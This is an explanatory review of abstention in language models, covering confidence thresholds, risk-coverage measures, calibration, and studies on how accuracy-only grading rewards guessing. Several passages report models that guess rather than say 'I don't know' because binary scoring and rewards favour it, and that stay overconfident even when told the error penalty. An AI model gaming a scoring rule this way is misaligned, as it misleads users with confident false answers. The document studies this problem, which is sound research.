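# Abstention in Language Models: External Confidence Thresholds and Trained Self-Assessment

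## What abstention is and where the decision is made

Abstention in language models means declining to answer a question, for example by replying "I don't know". A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it will usually continue a question with an answer. Take the question "In what year did the railway reach Tartu, Estonia?" After training, a model may be able to give the year reliably, may only loosely associate the event with the nineteenth century, or may have no usable information about it. In each case it can produce a year in the same fluent sentence, so the person who asked can't tell from the wording which case applies. If a model abstains when it would probably be wrong, it answers fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers are correct.

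The Tartu question has an answer, and the only doubt is whether the model can produce it. Other questions call for abstention because they rest on a false premise or leave out information needed to answer them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) excludes those cases from its tests, which use short factual questions with known answers and give the model no search results. Nearly all the direct evidence on abstention methods comes from such tests, and how far it holds for long answers or tool use is mostly unknown.

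### Two routes to "I don't know"

An external gate is a rule outside the answering model. The model first writes a candidate answer, here a year. A separate step then gives that answer a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. If the score clears a threshold, the user sees the year. Otherwise the system withholds the year and shows "I don't know", even though the model itself did not decline to answer. Researchers call this selective prediction or selective answering.

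Trained abstention uses further training to change when the model answers and when it declines, so that "I don't know" becomes one of the replies it may generate. Some methods do this with a reward that has separate values for correct answers, abstentions and errors. Trained abstention does not require a confidence score, and nothing outside the model checks the reply before the user reads it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, distinguish the two routes to abstention by where the decision is made. The operator of an external gate can change its confidence threshold at any time, so one model can serve uses with different tolerances for error. A model trained to abstain has a single built-in answer rate. However, training can also improve the answers themselves, which a gate does not change.

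The distinction is older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of predictive models that may decline to predict, describes three designs:

- A separated rejector looks only at the input, and typically filters out examples unlike anything in the training data.
- A dependent rejector also consults the predictor's output, often through a measure of confidence.
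- An integrated rejector shares a single model with the predictor, and rejection is one more possible output.

A gate that scores a candidate answer is a dependent rejector, and trained abstention corresponds to the integrated design. Much of what the survey reports about older systems also applies here. A dependent rejector can extend an existing model, but its quality depends heavily on the confidence measure. An integrated design lets prediction and rejection influence each other during learning, but this makes their effects inseparable in the finished model. When one algorithm learns both, changing the rejection rate may require complete retraining.

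### The source of the score and the place of the decision

Where a confidence score comes from is a separate question from where the decision to decline is made, though discussions of abstention often conflate the two. An external gate can use a score based on the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, agreement between several sampled answers, the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text), or the model's own judgement.

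The model's own judgement causes most of the confusion. A common way to obtain it is P(True), which Zhang and colleagues take from Kadavath and colleagues (2022). Once the model has proposed a year for the Tartu railway, the software sends the same model a new prompt with the question and the proposed year, to check whether it judges the answer true. The software takes the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False", rescales them to sum to one, and uses the rescaled probability of "True" as the score. This score is the model's assessment of its own answer, but a rule outside the model compares it with a threshold and withholds the year if the score is too low. An operator can change that rule without altering the model.

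| Method | Source of the confidence score | Place of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on the average log-probability of the answer | Token probabilities | Outside |
| Cutoff on how far repeated answers agree in meaning | Agreement between samples | Outside |
| Cutoff on the output of a small trained classifier | Activations | Outside |
| Cutoff on P(True) | The model's own judgement of its answer | Outside |
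| Trained reply of "I don't know" | No separate score; the reply is the decision | Inside |

A model can be trained to assess answers while the decision to abstain is still made outside it. Terven and colleagues leave the answering model frozen and train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, to predict whether a candidate answer is correct. The adapter learns from 8,000 question-and-answer pairs, four candidates for each of 2,000 questions. This trained copy of the model scores each candidate, and an external rule releases the candidate only if its estimated probability of being correct exceeds the threshold.

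The judgement can also be made before the model answers. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, train a model to read a problem and generate either "SELF-SOLVE" or "DELEGATE" before attempting it. "DELEGATE" hands the problem to a stronger system, so it is similar to "I don't know", and the model makes the decision itself. Yang and colleagues contrast P(True), which assesses a written answer, with Kadavath's P(IK), short for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model can answer. A gate could apply a cutoff to either score.

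### The threshold rule

How confident a system should be before it answers depends on what an error costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points, the error penalty. If the answer is correct with probability p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when p − (1 − p)L is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

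p > L/(1 + L) = t.

When the error penalty L is 0, the threshold t is also 0, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. Binary grading has this effect because it scores an abstention the same as an error. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With a penalty of 9, nine correct answers offset one mistake.

C. K. Chow of IBM set out the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow worked on pattern recognition, including optical page readers, where a rejected pattern went to a second scan or a human inspector. His system accepts the most probable class if its probability is at least 1 minus a "rejection threshold". That threshold is (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c), where W_r, W_c and W_e are the losses for a rejection, a correct recognition and an error. If these are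 0, −1 and L, the rejection threshold is 1/(1 + L), and the system accepts when the probability is at least L/(1 + L). This minimum probability is t in the notation used here, so Chow's threshold is 1 − t.

Terven and colleagues scale the same incentive differently. They award 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for an error, so answering scores p − t on average. At t = 0.85, a correct answer gains 0.15 points and an error loses 0.85. Dividing all three scores by 1 − t gives the earlier values of 1, 0 and −L.

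*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires only determining whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

An operator also doesn't have to assign a penalty to errors. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three goals: the lowest expected loss for a given rejection penalty, the most answers for a given error rate, and the fewest errors for a given number of answers. They prove that the same kind of rule is optimal for all three, with only the cutoff differing. The system accepts cases whose expected error is below the cutoff and rejects those above it. Cases exactly at the cutoff may need a random choice.

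The rule gives the right action for a given probability p of being correct, but it does not supply p. A language model produces only scores, which may or may not track p.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk measure how well a system that can abstain performs. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Franc and colleagues define selective risk only when coverage is above zero, so it is undefined for a system that never answers.

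Coverage and selective risk are each misleading on their own. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower selective risk, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

An invented example shows how the two numbers move together. A model answers ten questions with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The answers at 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 are wrong, and the other six are correct. An external gate releases every answer that scores above the threshold.

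| Threshold | Correct answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Selective risk | Total points, L = 0 | Total points, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 6 | −6 |
| 0.55 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 16.7% | 5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 4 | 4 |

With an error penalty of 3, the rule gives a threshold of 0.75, and that threshold does score highest. With no penalty, the order reverses and answering everything is best. The 0.75 threshold also withholds two correct answers, those at 0.6 and 0.3, along with the four wrong ones, and selective risk does not count that loss. Chow observed the same effect in character readers, where rejection removes some would-be correct recognitions along with the errors.

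Moving the threshold across its full range traces the risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. In the example, selective risk stays at 0% up to 40% coverage, jumps to 20% at 50%, dips to 16.7% at 60% and ends at 40% when the gate releases every answer. The curve dips because the example has so few answers; on a large test set, a good confidence score gives a curve that rises fairly steadily. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. A model with trained abstention normally yields a single point on this chart because it has no threshold to move.

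### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two different aspects of a confidence score's quality. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of answers scored at 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

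In the ten-answer example, the average confidence is 0.62 and 60% of the answers are correct, so the scores are about right on average, although ten answers are far too few to check calibration at each confidence level. The correct answer has the higher score in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

If every score is replaced with 0.6, calibration is perfect because 60% of the answers are correct. But the scores no longer discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, so AUROC is 0.5 and a gate can only release all ten answers or none. With an error penalty of 3, it should release none, for a total of 0 points instead of 4.

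Halving the original scores causes the opposite problem. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.83, but the most confident answer now scores 0.475 and a gate set at 0.75 releases nothing. A cutoff of 0.375 would release the same four answers as before. Finding that cutoff requires a set of questions with known answers, which can be used to check how often answers at each score level are correct.

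The property a gate needs therefore depends on the task. If the aim is to answer a fixed share of questions with the fewest errors, the score only has to rank cases by their expected error, which Franc and colleagues show is enough to build the optimal rule. If the aim is to respect a stated error penalty, the score must also be accurate around t. Terven and colleagues accordingly treat learning a more informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as separate steps. Their calibration step fits an S-shaped curve that turns raw scores into probabilities. A rising curve of this kind keeps the answers in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

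Trained abstention can fail in a similar way, even without a visible score, when a model declines about as often as it should but on the wrong questions. Yang and colleagues found this on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One version, trained on example decisions with written reasons, chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, whereas attempting every problem would have been right 81.8% of the time.

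## Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use binary grading, so an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer. Researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology argue that this scoring helps explain the persistence of hallucinations, by which they mean plausible but false statements. They set out the argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They then revised it for *Nature* and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

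The argument is that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text, leaves the model prone to stating falsehoods. Later training could replace many of those falsehoods with abstentions, but developers judge the model by scores that give no credit for abstaining.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Models can learn false statements from their training text. Kalai and colleagues set this cause aside by assuming that all the text is true, and prove that a model which fits it well will still produce some errors.

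The proof links generating text to an easier task, classifying text as valid or not. Half of the examples in the classification test come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If |E| is the number of plausible errors, the model classifies a text as valid when its probability is above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The theorem then gives

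error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate on the left is the chance that the model generates a false text. |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the source of its training text assign to the texts above the cutoff.

Suppose, for example, that the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it classifies all of them as errors. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a model that picks a date at random is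 wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half test. A false text above the cutoff makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Valid texts below the cutoff need a different step. The model gives the texts below the cutoff about the same total probability as the training source does, and the two totals differ by δ. Each valid text below the cutoff accounts for at most 1/|E| of probability, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the total goes to errors.

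The theorem allows a model that makes no errors because it always replies "I don't know", but such a model predicts its training text badly. In the birthday example, if the training source always states a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that the source never gives, so δ equals 1 and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the cutoff, scaling down all their probabilities slightly would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the training loss changes as this rescaling begins, so δ is zero wherever the loss is at a minimum and the model can make the adjustment. They treat δ as a weak measure of calibration because it tests the model's probabilities at only one cutoff.

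The result therefore applies to models that still match their training text. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all hallucination is inevitable, because a program with a fixed table of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. They also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In a short talk on the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) says that later training reduces both hallucination and calibration.

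### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use the theorem to predict that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, will be at least about the singleton rate. This is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

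Facts the model has seen once predict errors on facts it has never seen, through a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a sample of ten birthday statements, four might concern Einstein, three might concern Marie Curie, and three might concern people who appear once each. The singleton rate is then 3 in 10. Turing's method uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement will concern somebody new, because a sample with many names that appear only once suggests that many more names are still missing.

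In full, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. The corrections matter when the data are limited. With a singleton rate of 20%, a δ of zero and a million birthday examples, the formula guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With ten billion examples it guarantees about 19%.

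Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because the model learns to abstain as often as the writers did rather than when it lacks the information. Suppose 70% of the passages about a person's birthday give the date and 30% say "I don't know." A model that reproduces this pattern also abstains 30% of the time, whether or not it has learned the date.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the same idea to show that the bound is nearly tight. It describes a learner that memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, the learner abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This learner is perfectly calibrated, and with enough data its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

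This is a simplified setting in which every question has one correct answer, chosen at random, with only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues cite a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely supports the predicted relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration. They also note that the singleton rate doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, which usually appear in many places. These errors don't contradict the theorem, because it gives only a minimum error rate, but they must have another cause.

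Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model may represent some facts poorly. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

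### Why abstention never wins under binary grading

A developer can further train a pretrained model to abstain where it would otherwise guess, but binary grading gives the model no credit for doing so. This follows from the threshold rule, because an error penalty of 0 gives a threshold of 0. Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result, which holds for any beliefs the model has about the answer, however badly calibrated.

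Suppose a grader gives every abstention a score of 0 and at least one other reply a score of 1. The model may not know which reply that is, so its beliefs are probabilities over the possible answer keys. Every possible key marks at least one reply as correct, so the probabilities that each of the n possible replies is correct add up to at least 1. At least one reply must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being correct. That probability is also the reply's expected score, so the reply cannot be an abstention, which always scores 0. For any set of beliefs, then, some guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

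The advantage of guessing over abstaining can be very small. A random guess at a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average, or fewer than three points over a thousand questions. A random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options gains a quarter of a point on average.

A hypothetical model can reliably answer 40 questions on a 100-question test, and its guesses on the other 60 are right 10% of the time. If it guesses on all 60, it gets 6 more questions right and 54 wrong.

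| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess when unsure | 46 | 54 | 0 | 46 | −8 |
| Abstain when unsure | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Accuracy ranks the guessing model first, although more than half of its answers are wrong. The two policies tie when the penalty L is 1/9, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.1, the chance that a guess is right. With any larger penalty, abstaining scores higher.

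Two OpenAI models show the same pattern on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran both without stating how they would score the answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary on the company's website, gives somewhat different accuracies from an earlier test, 22% for the GPT-5 model and 24% for o4-mini, but the ranking is the same. With a penalty of one point per error, the figures in the table would give GPT-5-mini −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. A system that never answered would score zero, which is higher than both.

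In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not eliminate the problem, because the proof applies to any model, including one that can search. Binary grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to settle a question. They add that some questions have no available answer, so accuracy will not reach 100% in real use.

### How ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know"

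To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They took them from four influential public leaderboards, most of which they consulted in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are benchmarks with their own rankings.

| Benchmark | How it scores a reply | Credit for "I don't know" |
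|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| SWE-bench | Whether a software fix passes its tests | None |
| IFEval | Automatic checks that the reply follows instructions | None |
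| WildBench | Score from 1 to 10, given by a language model | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading, and the exception, WildBench, may also favour guessing. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, which could include "I don't know", scores 3 or 4 points. A fair reply with some problems, which can include hallucinations, scores 5 or 6.

Several of these benchmarks use a language model to compare answers with the reference, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. A confident wrong answer can then score a full point. Abstention also matters more on some of the ten tests than on others. A wrong fact misleads a user differently from a failed software fix, and a model rarely needs to say "I don't know" when asked to write a summary without commas.

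Some tests reward abstention. BBQ, which measures social bias, includes questions that the text does not give enough information to answer, and "unknown" is the correct option for those. HELM lists BBQ on a separate safety leaderboard. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the maximum error if they are all right.

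For this reason, Kalai and colleagues doubt that another specialist hallucination test would change much. A model that abstains appropriately might do well on the new test but still lose points on all the others.

### Does the scoring make models guess?

The proof shows which reply maximizes a score, but it does not show that models guess because developers use that score. Running a benchmark does not change a model, and OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Scores can affect models indirectly when developers use them to choose training data, methods and which version to release. The scoring rule affects a model directly only when a developer also uses it as a reward in training.

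The direct effect is easier to test. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) studied training in which a model attempts problems, software checks its answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that were rewarded. The researchers trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and an error or a refusal earned 0. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

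They then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions, two in mathematics and one of general questions such as where all aliens are located. After training, every model declined a smaller share of the questions in every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from declining 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one set to declining 8%. The final rate was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

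A second set of runs helps separate the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned a point. Qwen2.5-7B then declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems and 94% of the general questions, compared with 1% of each after standard training. Its accuracy on five tests of answerable mathematics stayed the same or fell by up to 8 percentage points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed on the mathematics questions until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

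Both sets of runs used the same training method, and the models kept or regained the ability to decline when declining was sometimes rewarded, so reinforcement learning does not always suppress refusals. However, the second set of runs also included unanswerable problems, and practice at recognizing them may explain part of the gain. Shi and colleagues did not try a penalty for wrong answers to ordinary questions. Recognizing that a problem lacks a necessary number is also different from recognizing that one does not remember a date.

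Terven and colleagues compare the two more directly on factual questions, in an appendix about their earlier experiments. They trained three models with a binary reward, and separately with a reward that penalized errors according to a threshold stated in the prompt. They tested both versions on new questions, 2,000 from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and 2,000 from NQ-Open, a dataset of questions typed into Google. The thresholds were 0.6 and 0.8, and scores are on the 1 − t and −t scale introduced earlier. The binary column below is calculated from the penalized score and the difference that they report.

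| Model | Dataset | Score after binary reward | Score after penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | −0.136 | −0.004 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | TriviaQA | −0.371 | −0.034 |
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | −0.133 | +0.034 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NQ-Open | −0.186 | −0.004 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | NQ-Open | −0.498 | −0.043 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-Open | −0.347 | −0.037 |

The penalized reward did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45. This would be expected if binary rewards encourage guessing, but low scores could also come from worse answers, and the appendix does not report how often each model answered. Only one of the six penalized results is above zero, the score for always abstaining, so the penalty mostly reduced losses without making answering better than abstaining at those thresholds.

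The two studies make it likely that a binary reward in training increases guessing. Neither tests whether leaderboards have the same effect by influencing developers' choices, and OpenAI's models complicate that claim. GPT-5-mini is newer than o4-mini, has lower accuracy on SimpleQA and abstains far more often, so the company was willing to release a model that ranks lower under binary grading. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that many training methods have reduced hallucinations while accuracy has remained the main score usually reported.

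Human preferences are another possible cause of guessing. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. If people tend to choose the more definite reply, this training would reward guessing even without leaderboards. Shi and colleagues mention a version of this explanation, in which preference data contain few refusals or fail to reward them. Changing how benchmarks score abstention would not remove that pressure, but a developer who trained a model to abstain would no longer lose points on the main tests.

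### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing benchmarks to penalize errors and to state the penalty in each question. They call a question with a stated scoring rule an open rubric, and one without it a closed rubric.

The rule can take two forms. The first is the error penalty used so far. In the second, an error earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t points. With t = 0.75, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the first form with L = 3. (The preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Both forms reward an answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used the second form in their main experiment because they considered it easier to understand.

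Penalties for errors are an old idea, as is Chow's rule for responding to them. Several school and university entrance exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, and candidates know the rule before they start. Tests of language models have usually applied the penalty during scoring, without telling the model. For example, the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 awards 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an error.

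A hidden penalty for wrong answers has to suit every question, and developers may disagree about its size. Expanding an acronym incorrectly does little harm, but giving the wrong number of people an elevator can carry may do a lot. Depending on the penalty size chosen, either a cautious model or a bolder one will score best. If the penalty is stated instead, one model can score best at every level by adjusting how often it answers.

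In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. At every stated threshold, a behaviorally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. Testers can check this by comparing correct answers and errors across thresholds, without requiring the model to state a probability.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026 they put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used default settings and did not equalize costs, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models.

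The method was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. This is an external gate in the sense used here, with agreement between the answers as its signal, although the same model judges whether they agree.

The researchers ran each model with and without the check, first under a closed rubric and then with a stated reward for abstaining. The thresholds were 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

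| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

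The first column of scores is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for all four models. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate, because the score at L = 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. GPT-5 was wrong on about 44% of questions without the check and about 14% with it. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see GPT-5 lose 7 points and miss the drop of about 30 points in its error rate.

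Under open rubrics, the consistency check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. At L = 0, however, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The small gains at L = 0 therefore show that choosing between two attempts helps accuracy, but they are not evidence that a method based on abstention does.

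The second column also shows that a hidden penalty of 1 is enough to make the check worthwhile. An open rubric also lets the model adjust its answers. Without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

The four models did not abstain often enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. Under an open rubric, a negative score is evidence of overconfidence, because the model was told the penalty for an error and still gave too many wrong answers.

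GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini when the question stated that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, answering 21.8% of questions correctly against o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's share of unanswered questions dropped from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, which is close to the rate for guesses in the invented example. Its accuracy had been lower in the first test because it declined to guess.

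In this experiment on incentives, the researchers changed prompts and added a check, but did not train any model on open rubrics or observe developers responding to a new leaderboard.

### When nobody states a threshold

Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. They suggest that closed tests could measure whether a model can judge the stakes by applying a penalty suited to each situation, but they expect the harms to be hard to assess. The preprint offers a partial solution, since the rule can also go in the system message, the instructions that an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. A company running a medical service could set a high threshold there without relying on its users to set one.

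A model still needs a default for users who don't state a rubric. It could follow every stated rubric correctly and still guess when none is given. Testing only with stated rubrics would not reveal this, so a benchmark would also have to include questions without one and decide how heavily to penalize errors on them.

Dividing replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is also difficult because some replies don't fit neatly into any of the three. If the answer is a date in late September, a model might reply "sometime in autumn", which is true and may be useful. It might also say "I would guess September 30", ask which of two people the user means, or give a long answer with one false detail. Kalai and colleagues call the three-way division deliberately simple and would like tests to handle hedged language as well. They defend it as at least leaving room for "I don't know", which binary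 grading does not. A grader using it would still have to decide whether "sometime in autumn" counts as an answer, and a model trained against that grader would learn to be vague in whatever way the grader accepted.

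## Gating answers on an outside confidence score

An external gate that follows the threshold rule must calibrate the score, turning it into a probability, before comparing it with the threshold. Terven and colleagues built such a gate around the open model Qwen3-14B. The Tartu railway question, with invented numbers, illustrates how the gate works.

The model first writes one answer, say 1876. The gate scores this answer with P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct. Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. Suppose the logit for "True" is 4 higher than the logit for "False", which makes P(True) 0.98. On questions with known answers, however, the model has been right less often than such probabilities imply, so calibration lowers the figure to 0.73. If the penalty for an error is 3 points, the threshold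 t is 0.75, so 0.73 is too low and the user sees "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 point, t drops to 0.5 and the user sees 1876.

Because a gate cannot correct a wrong year, its value depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Scores from token probabilities

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token as it goes. The simplest confidence score averages the logarithms of these probabilities. For an answer of n tokens, the mean log-probability is

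s = (1/n) × [ln P(token 1) + … + ln P(token n)],

where each probability takes the question and the earlier tokens into account. A score closer to zero means greater confidence. The score costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the probabilities.

The average corrects for length. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.59, while fifty such tokens have a joint probability of 0.005, although the model is equally sure of every token. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that the probability of a whole answer becomes a poor guide to correctness as answers get longer.

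But averaging can hide a single doubtful token. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the year has 0.1, the average corresponds to 0.88 per token, which looks fairly safe. Zhang and colleagues average only over the tokens of the final answer and leave out the reasoning before it. On mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues tried using the lowest token probability as the score instead.

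For P(True), let ℓ_T and ℓ_F be the logits of "True" and "False". The score is

P(True) = e^ℓ_T / (e^ℓ_T + e^ℓ_F).

This takes one extra prompt, and the model doesn't have to write a reply because the software uses only the two logits. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced the score and reported that performance improved when the model could consider several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them.

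The typical failure of P(True) is overconfidence. The model that wrote the answer also judges it, so the false belief behind a wrong answer can also lead the model to endorse it. Terven and colleagues first used the uncalibrated score on TriviaQA, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The gate released answers to 71.0% of the questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. If the scores had been accurate probabilities, at most 35% of the released answers would have been wrong even at the lower threshold, and at most 15% at the higher one.

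### Agreement between sampled answers

Asking the same question several times gives another kind of evidence. If a model has reliably learned the year, it should keep giving the same one, whereas guesses tend to vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation after grouping answers that mean the same thing.

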